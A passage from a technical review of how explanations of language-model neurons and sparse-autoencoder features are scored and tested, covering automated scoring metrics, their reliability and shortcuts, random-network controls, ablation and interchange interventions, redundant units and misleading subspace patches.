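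The published examples also raise doubts about whether the groups are separate meanings. An earlier method described one Llama neuron as active on the names of particular American cities, such as Corvallis and Rolla, mostly in contexts like universities. NeuronScope gives it three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns known for notable institutions, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. Each is a broader version of the one before, and if the earlier description is right, the last is much too broad. For another neuron, the first draft included words about calculating and computing, but none of the six final explanations mentions them.

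Scoring each explanation separately makes errors in the whole set hard to see. A narrow explanation can score well on its own group of passages while the set still misses some of what activates the neuron, and a single explanation that covers every town in the world makes the set too broad. Measuring the precision and recall of the combined explanation would reveal both errors, provided the test inputs include town names that don't activate the neuron.

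## What automated explanation scores respond to

Most researchers who label SAE features now use language models both to write the labels and to check them. The formulas in the previous section take the concept vector as given, but in an automated pipeline, a model produces it after reading the label and a few test passages. The score therefore also depends on which passages are used, how the software prepared them and how well the model does the task.

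### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

The pipeline keeps the two steps that Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL. One language model, the explainer, describes what a unit's strongly activating passages have in common. A second, the scorer, uses this explanation to predict where the unit is active in test passages.

Simulation scores need a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute for a dictionary with millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced two yes-or-no tasks that take less. In **detection**, the scorer decides whether a passage contains any token that activates the unit. In **fuzzing**, some tokens are marked, and the scorer decides whether all of them fit the explanation. In one example from the fuzzing prompt, the explanation is about the tight end position in American football, so marks around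 "tight end" are correct and marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence about coaches are incorrect.

**Purity** comes from FADE, a framework that Puri and colleagues published in 2025. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept in the explanation, from 0 to 2. The researcher drops the passages rated 1 and ranks the rest by the unit's activation, highest first. For each passage rated 2, the researcher calculates the share of passages rated 2 up to and including that one. Purity is the average of these shares. If the first and third of three passages are rated 2, purity is $(1 + 2/3)/2 \approx 0.83$. Purity is low when passages unrelated to the explanation activate the unit strongly.

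According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), each major SAE publication has adapted automated scoring differently, and the scores often don't show statistically significant differences between SAE architectures. The architectures may be equally easy to explain, or noise may be hiding the differences.

### How much of a score survives a repeat

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured the noise in these scores by changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They scored SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, on all four metrics, aiming for about 250 features per experiment. They varied four things: the corpus (two collections of web text, Wikipedia or computer code), the ten passages randomly drawn from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) and the wording of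 the explanation (the original or one of three paraphrases). Gemini Flash was always the scorer.

Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the features' typical scores and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across repeats. If these are 0.04 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.8, and most of the spread in the scores reflects lasting differences between features. If repeats of one feature differ as much as scores of different features do, the ICC is about zero, and an estimate can come out slightly negative. Each cell below gives the value for Pythia-160M and then the one for Apertus-8B.

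| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation barely changes its simulation score, which suggests that the scorer responds to the meaning rather than the exact words. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, but when GPT-4o-mini wrote them for Pythia, the ICC was still 0.80. But almost none of the score differences between features persist when new passages are drawn. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical explanations about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the explanations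 were so similar, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation to the test passages.

They also compared the pipeline's influence with that of the SAE architecture. For simulation on Pythia-160M, they attribute 59% of the variance to the draw and less than 7% to the architecture in the main text, but 50% and 2% in an appendix table. By either set of figures, someone who scores two kinds of SAE on one draw each could easily mistake a lucky draw for a better SAE.

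But the draws differ by more than chance should allow. The average simulation score across the Pythia features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. With about 240 features, independent random samples should move this average by only about 0.02. The averages for Apertus follow almost the same pattern (0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13), so something that affected every feature must have changed from draw to draw. Van der Ben and colleagues don't identify it. Ordinary resampling might therefore matter less than the 50% and 59% figures suggest.

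This problem affects their comparison of rankings less, because raising every score equally doesn't change the order. They took the $k$ best-scoring features from each of two draws and divided the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. For random lists from $N$ features, this ratio is about $k/(2N-k)$, or 0.02 for lists of ten from 239 features. For simulation, the measured ratio was 0.82 times the chance value in Pythia and 0.97 times in Apertus, so two lists of ten shared less than one feature on average. Between paraphrases, it was 28 times the chance value in Pythia, or about seven shared features out of ten. Researchers who study a dictionary's ten best-explained features may therefore be choosing them more or less at random.

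The other metrics also have problems. Detection looks the most stable overall, but its score can change only in steps of 0.05 because it is based on yes-or-no answers for ten activating passages and ten random ones. This coarseness partly explains why the algebra feature scored exactly 0.65 in all five draws. The average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where chance is 0.5, so there was little signal that could have been consistent. The implementation may be at fault, since language models do much better in the fuzzing runs discussed below. For simulation, Van der Ben and colleagues describe predictions for each token, but the prompt they print asks for one number per text, so their results may not carry over to other pipelines.

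The effects of changing the corpus are harder to interpret, since a feature may really behave differently in code than in ordinary prose. But that difference can't explain why the top-ten lists for simulation overlapped no more than expected by chance between the two collections of web text. Another problem is that very different explanations of the same feature can all score well. For one Apertus feature, the explainer wrote about headings, physical properties, the attribution of statements or assembly language, depending on the corpus. The four explanations had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. Each score shows at most that the explanation worked on text from its own corpus.

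### Answering without the explanation

Even a stable score might not depend on the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested how well simple rules do on the same test items without using the explanation or the text. Most of the items come from Neuronpedia, a website that stores explanations of SAE features and the scorers' answers. Chen took 500 random features from GPT-2 small, with a total of 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama-3.1-70B.

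For each feature, the software takes 20 passages that activate it and cuts each to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the most strongly activating token is usually the ninth, in the centre. The software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in the passage, and the correct answer for these passages is yes. It then takes five passages that don't activate the feature and uses a random number generator to choose which tokens to mark. The correct answer for these is no. The software resets the generator to the same seed each time, so the marks land in the same positions, and almost never on the centre token.

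Someone could therefore answer nearly every item correctly by saying yes whenever the centre token is marked. This centre rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

The number of marks also distinguishes activating passages from inactive ones, and a rule that uses only this number scored 0.969. The inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and the activating ones 1.9, because the software gives each inactive passage as many marks as a typical activating passage has active tokens, but leaves the weakly active tokens in activating passages unmarked.

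Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to infer which version of the software produced the runs and reconstruct the marks from its code. If that inference is wrong, only the positions of the marks in the inactive passages change, so Chen also worked out the result for random positions. An inactive passage with 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would then have one on the centre about 21% of the time, and the centre rule's balanced accuracy would drop to 0.880. That is still above the language models' average, but the rule would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no clear advantage. The result for the number of marks is safer because it doesn't depend on their positions.

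None of this shows that the scorers used these cues. They did worse than the centre rule, so they can't simply have been following it. On the few items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, they mostly gave the right one. For example, three scorers each saw 11 activating passages with an unmarked centre and accepted 9, 9 and 10. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because they did somewhat better on features where counting marks also worked well. They may have noticed the number, or both tasks may be easier for features with sharply defined activity.

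A model can learn such regularities through training. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. When the network was trained with explanations, its predictions for features it had not seen in training had a correlation of 0.526 with the real activations. When it was trained without any explanations, the correlation was 0.438, or 83% as high.

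Simulation scores have a different weakness, which a formula in Chen's paper makes precise. The correlation between real and predicted activations splits into two parts:

$$\text{correlation} = \rho_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-\beta)(1-\hat\beta)} + \rho_{\text{between}}\sqrt{\beta\hat\beta}.$$

Here $\rho_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens, and $\rho_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the passages' average activations and average predictions. The quantity $\beta$ is the share of the variance in activations that lies between passages, and $\hat\beta$ is the same share for the predictions. A scorer that predicts the same value for every token in a passage can still score as high as $\sqrt{\beta}$, which it reaches if that value is the passage's average activation.

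In a top-and-random sample, predictions that only separate the top passages from the random ones can score higher than a real simulator. GPT-4's published simulations of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons had an average score of 0.160. Predicting 1 throughout each neuron's five most strongly activating passages and 0 everywhere else gives 0.227. OpenAI's files list those five passages first, but GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it couldn't have exploited it. A simulator could still reach a similar score by recognising which passages suit the explanation, without locating the active tokens in them.

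Chen then tried 64-token passages without the position cue, placing the strongest activation at random. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of generating text. Over 49 features, it reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given explanations of other features. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from differences within passages, so Jev was mostly finding the right tokens. The best rule that always predicts activity at the same position scored 0.015. Jev's maker has not disclosed the model's design or training data, but the open model Llama-3.1-8B showed the same contrast. It scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so language models can make real use of explanations.

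Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's centred passages, at 0.478. The two sets also differ in length and in their share of inactive passages, so the cue may not explain the whole difference. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and Chen's preregistered test didn't show that the cue changes which features rank highest. With one scorer and 49 features, the test might have missed a modest effect.

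### Good scores for an untrained network

Even a scorer that takes full account of the explanation may give high scores to features of little interest. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a further control, they kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token occurred.

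For each SAE, Llama-3.1-70B explained 100 randomly chosen features and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap was wider in small models, and earlier work with one-layer networks had also found a clear difference, so the scores can sometimes separate trained networks from random ones.

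An untrained network can still have features that are easy to explain, because it turns the same word into the same vector each time. An SAE can then find a feature that is active only on that word, and "the word 'cat'" may be an accurate explanation of it. In the control, a word has no fixed vector, so there is no such feature to find. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero if a single token accounts for all of a feature's activity. It was generally low in the random networks. In the trained network, it rose in later layers, as expected if those layers respond to more abstract properties.

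So the scores aren't necessarily wrong about the features of a random network. They support an input claim, which may be true. But a high average score doesn't show that the SAE has recovered something the network learned.

The control also bears on Chen's results. If Llama-3.1-70B had been getting answers right from the marks alone, it should have done well on the control too, since the marks don't depend on whether a feature makes sense. It scored near chance, which suggests it made little use of them. This argument works only if Heap and colleagues used software that placed marks the way Chen describes, and the software has changed over time.

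### Scoring features without an explanation

A low score can mean that a feature has no clear pattern or that the explainer described the pattern badly. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) separated these possibilities by leaving the explanation out. In their intruder test, a person or a language model sees five short passages with some tokens highlighted. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the task is to pick out the one that doesn't activate it at all. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

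Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs trained on a small language model, and averaged 65% accuracy. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features similarly (rank correlation 0.85) but tended to do worse. A feature can therefore have a recognisable pattern even if nobody has put it into words, and a poor detection score for such a feature would be due to the explainer.

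The intruder test removes variation due to the explainer or the wording, but its results still depend on the choice of passages. The intruder's highlighted tokens are chosen at random, so a reader may spot it because the highlights look arbitrary, without seeing what the other four passages share. A feature of a random network that is active on one word should also pass easily. The test measures whether a feature's activity looks regular to a reader, not whether a particular explanation is right or whether the feature results from training.

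### Controls for reliability and validity

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives nearly the same result, and valid if it measures what people take it to measure. A reliable score may not be valid. On Neuronpedia's items, for example, the centre rule would have nearly the same accuracy on every repeat, but that accuracy wouldn't change at all if every explanation were wrong. An unreliable score can't be a good measure of any lasting property of a feature. The experiments above suggest four controls.

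| Control | What the experimenter does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated draws | Scores the same features again on new samples of passages | Reliability |
| Shuffled explanations | Gives the scorer the explanation of a different feature | Validity: whether the score depends on the explanation |
| Explanation-free rule | Finds the best score that simple rules can reach on the same items | Validity: whether the items give the answer away |
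| Random network | Runs the whole pipeline on a copy with random weights | Validity: whether a high score is evidence of something learned |

When scores are computed on repeated draws, van der Ben and colleagues recommend treating them with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as random lists would. The average over many features can be stable even when individual scores are not, so researchers who select particular features also need to check the overlap.

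Testing a scorer with shuffled explanations doesn't make the explanation-free rule unnecessary. A scorer might fall to chance with shuffled explanations because it rejects everything when the explanation doesn't suit the text, yet rely on cues when the explanation does. On Neuronpedia's centred passages, Jev kept only 6% of its score with shuffled explanations, but the centre rule alone scored higher than Jev did with the right explanations. The level of Jev's score on those passages is therefore poor evidence that the explanations are good.

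It would be better to remove the cues, which Chen proposes doing by giving each inactive passage the marks from a randomly chosen activating passage of the same length for the same feature. The marks would then have the same distribution in both groups, so any rule that uses only the marks would have an expected balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5. Chen proved this but didn't build such a test. The software also needs to keep passages shown to the explainer out of the test set. In one current version, 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature had also been shown to the explainer.

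Agreement with human opinion is weaker evidence of validity than these controls. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an automated score for image features matched people's impressions of explanation quality in a user study. This shows only that the score tracks what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

Of the four baselines, only the random network addresses where a feature comes from, and comparing average scores may be too crude to establish that. A trained network may have many single-word features that a random one would also have, along with others it could only have acquired through training. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how abstract the features are. The entropy of a feature's activity over tokens is a rough guide to this.

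## Testing whether the network uses a unit

All the scores so far come from observing a network as it runs, so the French neuron with no outgoing weights could do perfectly on all of them. To test a role claim, an experimenter has to change the unit's activation while the network processes an input and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

### What to put in place of the activation

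The experimenter runs the network up to the unit's layer, overwrites the unit's activation, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The main interventions differ in the value they substitute, so a change in the output shows something different for each.

| Intervention | New value | What a change in the output supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The output depends on the unit not being zero |
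| Mean ablation | The unit's average over a set of inputs | The output depends on how the unit's value on this input differs from its average |
| Resampled ablation | The unit's value on some other input | The output depends on something about the unit that varies between inputs |
| Interchange intervention | The unit's value on an input that differs in a known way | If the output changes to the predicted answer, the unit carries that difference and later layers respond to it |
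| Steering | A high value, held fixed | The unit can push the output in this direction, though it may not normally do so |

Experimenters often measure the change in logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. The margin is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. If the margin drops below zero, the model scores the wrong answer higher than the right one.

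The result of an ablation can depend on the value that replaces the activation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capital cities with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons with large effects. Setting them to zero reduced the margin between the answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 activations with their averages, or with their values on other capital questions, also had almost no effect. The activations hardly vary between questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical difference from their average of only 0.12. They act much like a constant that the network adds on every question, so zeroing them removes something the network needs but that isn't specific to any capital. Zeroing had the same effect on reworded and new questions,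 so testing more questions wouldn't have exposed the problem.

Setting a neuron to zero can also be too mild a change, because a neuron whose activation can be negative isn't necessarily "off" at zero. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found that setting neurons associated with particular languages to zero didn't have the intended effect, and instead used −1 for Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 for Mistral-Nemo. Using negative values may be reasonable, but someone who tries values until the expected effect appears needs to try the same values on other neurons too.

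A large effect may have nothing to do with the unit's label. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct turned its answers to simple questions into garbled characters. One of the questions was about the capital of France, but the garbled answer isn't evidence that the three neurons represent Paris. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) makes the point more generally: zeroing a neuron can show how important it is, but not whether its description is right.

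Random controls reveal some of these cases. In one of the models in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), ablating random hidden states reduced accuracy on grammatical tests nearly as much as ablating hidden states chosen for their relation to grammar. But Yavuz's 12 neurons passed a random control, so experimenters also need to replace the activations with values from other inputs.

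### Swapping one year for another

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They illustrate the test with the prompt "The year after Y is", where the model should answer Y + 1. Suppose a neuron's label is "years". The experimenter runs the model on a source input, "The year after 2000 is", and records the neuron's activation. The experimenter then runs the model on a base input, "The year after 2023 is", and replaces the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If later layers get the year from this neuron, the model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the label has failed the test on this pair of inputs.

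Write $M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b)$ for the model's run on base input $b$ with unit $a$ set to its value on source input $s$, and $\tau$ for the function that reads the answer from a run. The intervention succeeds on the pair if

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big).$$

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of input pairs on which the intervention succeeds. Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by how confidently a method assigned them a concept, swapped the top $K$ percent together, and called the resulting accuracy IIA@K. A ranking that puts the neurons responsible for a concept at the top should reach a high IIA at a small $K$.

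Huang and colleagues tested six concepts with two tasks each, such as converting miles to kilometres for numbers and naming a country's capital for locations. Each test used 256 pairs of inputs, all of which the model answered correctly without an intervention. They compared three ways of ranking neurons: by GPT-4's explanation scores, at random, and by a correlation measure that favoured neurons with high activations on the concept's tokens and low activations on other tokens.

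GPT-4's ranking did about as well as the random ranking on most tasks. It did better for numbers, but still far worse than the correlation ranking, which was clearly the best throughout. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by correlation, which is still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

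Two features of the design weaken this result as evidence against the labels. First, the correlation ranking used activations on the test inputs, whereas GPT-4's scores came from unrelated text. Second, the source and base inputs both contained members of the concept, which makes the test stricter than many labels require. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on every year and 0 on everything else. "Years" is a perfect label for it, but swapping its value between 2000 and 2023 replaces a 3 with a 3, so the output doesn't change. The neuron fails the test even if later layers use it to recognise that the prompt contains a year. A unit with a low IIA may therefore still signal that some member of the concept is present, although a high IIA is good evidence that the unit encodes *which* member it is.

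The correlation ranking's success doesn't show that correlation can safely replace intervention in general. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranked neurons by how much ablating them lowered the right answer's log-probability, and separately by how much information their activations carried about which of two classes a text belonged to. The rankings can disagree because only the first involves changing the model.

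### Single neurons since 2023

The negative result for single neurons doesn't hold for every model and task. Yavuz studied questions that take two steps to answer. One of them requires identifying the main character of *The Lion King* (Simba) and then a character connected with him (Scar). For each question, Yavuz found 12 neurons with large effects and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In three small models from different families, this made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did. In 8 of the 28 cases, changing one neuron was enough.

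Part of this effect is disruption, since giving the 12 neurons their values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin. If an intervention mostly damages the right answer, the model may answer "Simba" even if the neurons carry no information about Simba. But the original swap also typically raised Simba-type answers by 4.1 logits while lowering the right answers by 3.7, so disruption can't explain the whole effect. Yavuz also searched for neurons with large effects rather than starting from labels, so the result shows that one neuron can change an answer, but not that explanations help find such neurons.

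*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a more specific effect in a model that fills in digits in a puzzle. In 1,000 board positions where two cells each had only one possible digit, mean-ablating the neuron or neurons associated with one cell lowered the logit of its correct digit by 11.4, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. The second cell is a better control than random neurons because the same ablation could have damaged both answers, but it damaged only the one predicted from the neurons' role.

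Small groups of neurons can matter in GPT-2 XL too. *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons* (2024) tested whether the model associates certain sounds with gender, as people do. Ablating the top five neurons for this task reduced the measured association from 0.51 to 0.34, and doubling the activations of the top neurons strengthened it. The same procedure didn't produce this pattern in a related task on sounds and shapes, where the model had shown no human-like association.

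### Descriptions built from a unit's effect

Since labels written from a unit's inputs may be a poor guide to its effects, one can instead write the label from the effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways to do this. The cheaper one, VocabProj, passes the unit's direction $v$ straight to the last step of the model, which turns activations into logits:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v).$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before it, and $w$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. A language model reads the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest entries and writes a description. Computing $w$ takes a single matrix multiplication, but it skips all the layers between the unit and the output. TokenChange includes those layers. The experimenter runs the model on 32 random snippets of text, with and without the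 unit held at a high value, and gives the language model the tokens whose logits changed most on average.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored descriptions with the steering test mentioned earlier, in which a judge picks which of three sets of texts matches a description. Their judge was GPT-4o mini. Each set held 12 short texts, which the model wrote from three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with a feature amplified at four strengths. The two wrong sets came from other randomly chosen features. Finding a strength that has an effect without ruining the text is hard, so the team set the strengths by how much they changed the model's predictions.

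The output-based descriptions usually did better on this test, while descriptions written from activating text usually did better on a test of predicting which sentences activate the feature. The largest differences were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of description generally worked best on both tests. For SAE features in Gemma 2, the combinations scored 6 to 10 points above the best single method. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention that *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on interventions. If that is typical, choosing the features with the best input-based scores would be a poor way to find ones to steer with.

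Input-based and output-based descriptions often agree. Among 100 features whose descriptions passed both tests, Gur-Arieh and colleagues judged the two descriptions similar for 41. For 23, the output-based description was a more general version of the input-based one, and for another 23, the two covered different aspects that made sense together. They found no clear relation for the other 13.

Output-based methods can also describe "dead" features, which are inactive on every text in a dataset, so an input-based method has no examples to work from. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for such features from the tokens and descriptions that the two methods produced. They activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) and 9% of those in the network's layers of neurons. Most of the successful prompts were just a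 start-of-text marker and one token, so the result shows that the features weren't really dead, but it is weaker evidence that their descriptions are right.

The steering test favours output-based methods to some extent. TokenChange bases its description on the effects of amplifying a feature, and the test then amplifies the same feature. Neither step shows what the feature does at its normal values. The judge also only has to distinguish the feature from two random ones, so a vague description can pass. A good score shows that steering with the feature should have roughly the described effect. For understanding the model's ordinary behaviour, it makes more sense to keep both an input and an output description, as *ADAG* (2026) does. It uses one prompt to describe the text that activates a neuron and another to describe the continuations that the neuron promotes or suppresses.

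### Which units a network can do without

Ablating every unit separately takes too long, so experiments like these usually start from a shortlist. Researchers make it by ranking units with a score that is faster to compute. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rankings identify units that a language model can lose without harm. Their units are the individual outputs of the matrix multiplications inside each layer, between 377,000 and 3.5 million per model. They silenced the lowest-ranked 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, without retraining, and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

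Three of the rankings don't use the model's output. They rank units by the size of their weights, by their average activation, or by Wanda, which multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input. Two others trace a prediction back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides credit for the output among the units one layer at a time. Integrated gradients averages a derivative along a path from zero to the actual value. The last ranking averages the ranks from these two.

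| Ranking | Llama-3.2-1B, lowest 5% silenced | Llama-3.2-1B, lowest 30% silenced | Llama-3.1-8B, lowest 30% silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 993 | 548,318 | 762,286 |
| Weight size | about 13,100 | 364,252 | about 1,050,000 |
| Wanda | 844 | 359,248 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 430 | 93,828 | 139,874 |
| LRP | 21.1 | 288 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.8 | 603 | 98 |
| Average of the last two | 22.3 | 149 | 66 |

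The perplexity of the intact 1B model is 16.5, so even the best ranking did some damage at 5%. At 30%, the average of LRP and integrated gradients did far better than the rankings that ignore the output, but it still badly damaged the model. The 8B model's average accuracy on eight standard tasks fell from 67% to 39%, compared with around 30% for the destroyed models. Eswar and colleagues found one case of removal without loss. In Gemma-3-12B, silencing the 5% of units with the lowest Wanda scores or average activations left perplexity at 19.0, though both rankings did badly beyond 10%.

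A unit's average activation is thus a poor guide to whether the network needs it, even though the measurement is very stable. When Eswar and colleagues computed the scores from 8 text samples instead of 128, the ranking by average activation barely changed (rank correlation 0.994). Wanda's ranking changed even less (0.9998), and LRP's changed the most (0.913). The explanation scores in the previous section were also repeatable, which didn't guarantee that they measured the right thing.

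One of their controls weakens the case for LRP. They silenced as many units in each layer as LRP had chosen, but picked them at random. In the 8B model, this gave a perplexity of 459, which is better than the 830 from LRP's choice. On that model, LRP beat the other rankings by choosing the right layers, and its choice of units within those layers did not help. Integrated gradients passed the same control easily, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301 for the random units.

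Silencing 30% of a network's units puts it in a state that never occurred in training, so the damage may partly come from the unfamiliar state itself. Eswar and colleagues argue that this effect cancels out if one also silences the *highest*-ranked 30% and subtracts one perplexity from the other. But subtraction removes the effect only if it adds the same amount to both perplexities, which is doubtful once they reach the hundreds of thousands. For the random ranking in Gemma-3-12B, the difference should have been about zero but was about −3 billion. The comparison between rankings in the table is more convincing, because the same number of units is silenced under every ranking, and some rankings lead to thousands of times less damage than others.

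### When two units carry the same signal

Ablating units one at a time can miss units that the network relies on. Suppose that units $a$ and $b$ are both 1 on French text and 0 on English text, and that a neuron in the next layer outputs 1 if $a + b$ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| Text | Intervention | $a + b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | None | 2 | 1 |
| French | Set $a$ to 0 | 1 | 1 |
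| French | Set $b$ to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| French | Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English | None | 0 | 0 |
| English | Set $a$ to its French value | 1 | 1 |

Removing either unit changes nothing, although the output depends on these two units and nothing else. Removing both reveals the dependence. Yavuz measures this with the interaction between two units,

$$I(a,b) = \Delta(\{a,b\}) - \Delta(\{a\}) - \Delta(\{b\}),$$

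where $\Delta$ is the effect of intervening on a set of units. In the example, it is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. If the units' effects simply added up, it would be zero.

The last row shows that an interchange intervention can also reveal the dependence, but only in one direction. Giving $a$ its French value on English text switches the output on, but giving $a$ its English value on French text doesn't change the output. If the later neuron needed $a + b$ to be at least 1.5, removing either unit on French text would switch the output off, and adding only one on English text would do nothing. A null result for one unit in one direction is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use that unit.

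In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million prompts to look for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that tend to matter on the same prompts. One group has six neurons in six different layers. After "an", it promotes words that start with a vowel. Removing any one of the six does almost no damage, but removing all six changes the model's most likely continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

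They measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. On 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", the median was 4.99 without the six neurons and close to zero without six random ones. In the reverse test, they kept the six neurons, along with four that matter on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed the rest of the roughly 86,000 neurons in those layers. The median was only 0.053. So the group is close to both necessary and sufficient for what these layers contribute after "an", although no single member looks necessary.

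This case may not be typical. With groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts. On the other prompts, the computation may involve more neurons, or their search may have missed the right group.

Redundancy also limits what a positive result shows. For each two-step question, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. Several different groups may therefore each be able to change the answer, and finding one doesn't show that the others play no part.

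In these examples, all the redundant units are active from the start, but a network may also contain backups that become active only after an ablation. Yavuz cites work by Wang and colleagues on components of GPT-2 that take over when others are ablated, and by McGrath and colleagues on what they call the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for missing ones. An experimenter could then remove everything the network normally uses for a task and still see little change.

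### Patching a direction can open a dormant path

Positive results carry a further risk when the unit is a direction rather than a neuron. For a direction $v$ of length 1, an interchange intervention changes the layer's activations only along $v$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h(b) + \big(v \cdot h(s) - v \cdot h(b)\big)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a toy network to show how this can mislead. The network turns a number $x$ into three activations, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The signal travels through the third neuron. The first neuron varies with the input but has no outgoing connection, and the second has an outgoing connection but is always 0.

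With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along $v = (1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which involves only the first two neurons, changes the activations from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The direction passes the test perfectly, although neither of its neurons normally affects the output. It passes because the first neuron differs between the two inputs, and the patch writes part of that difference into the second neuron, which can affect the output but does so only when patched.

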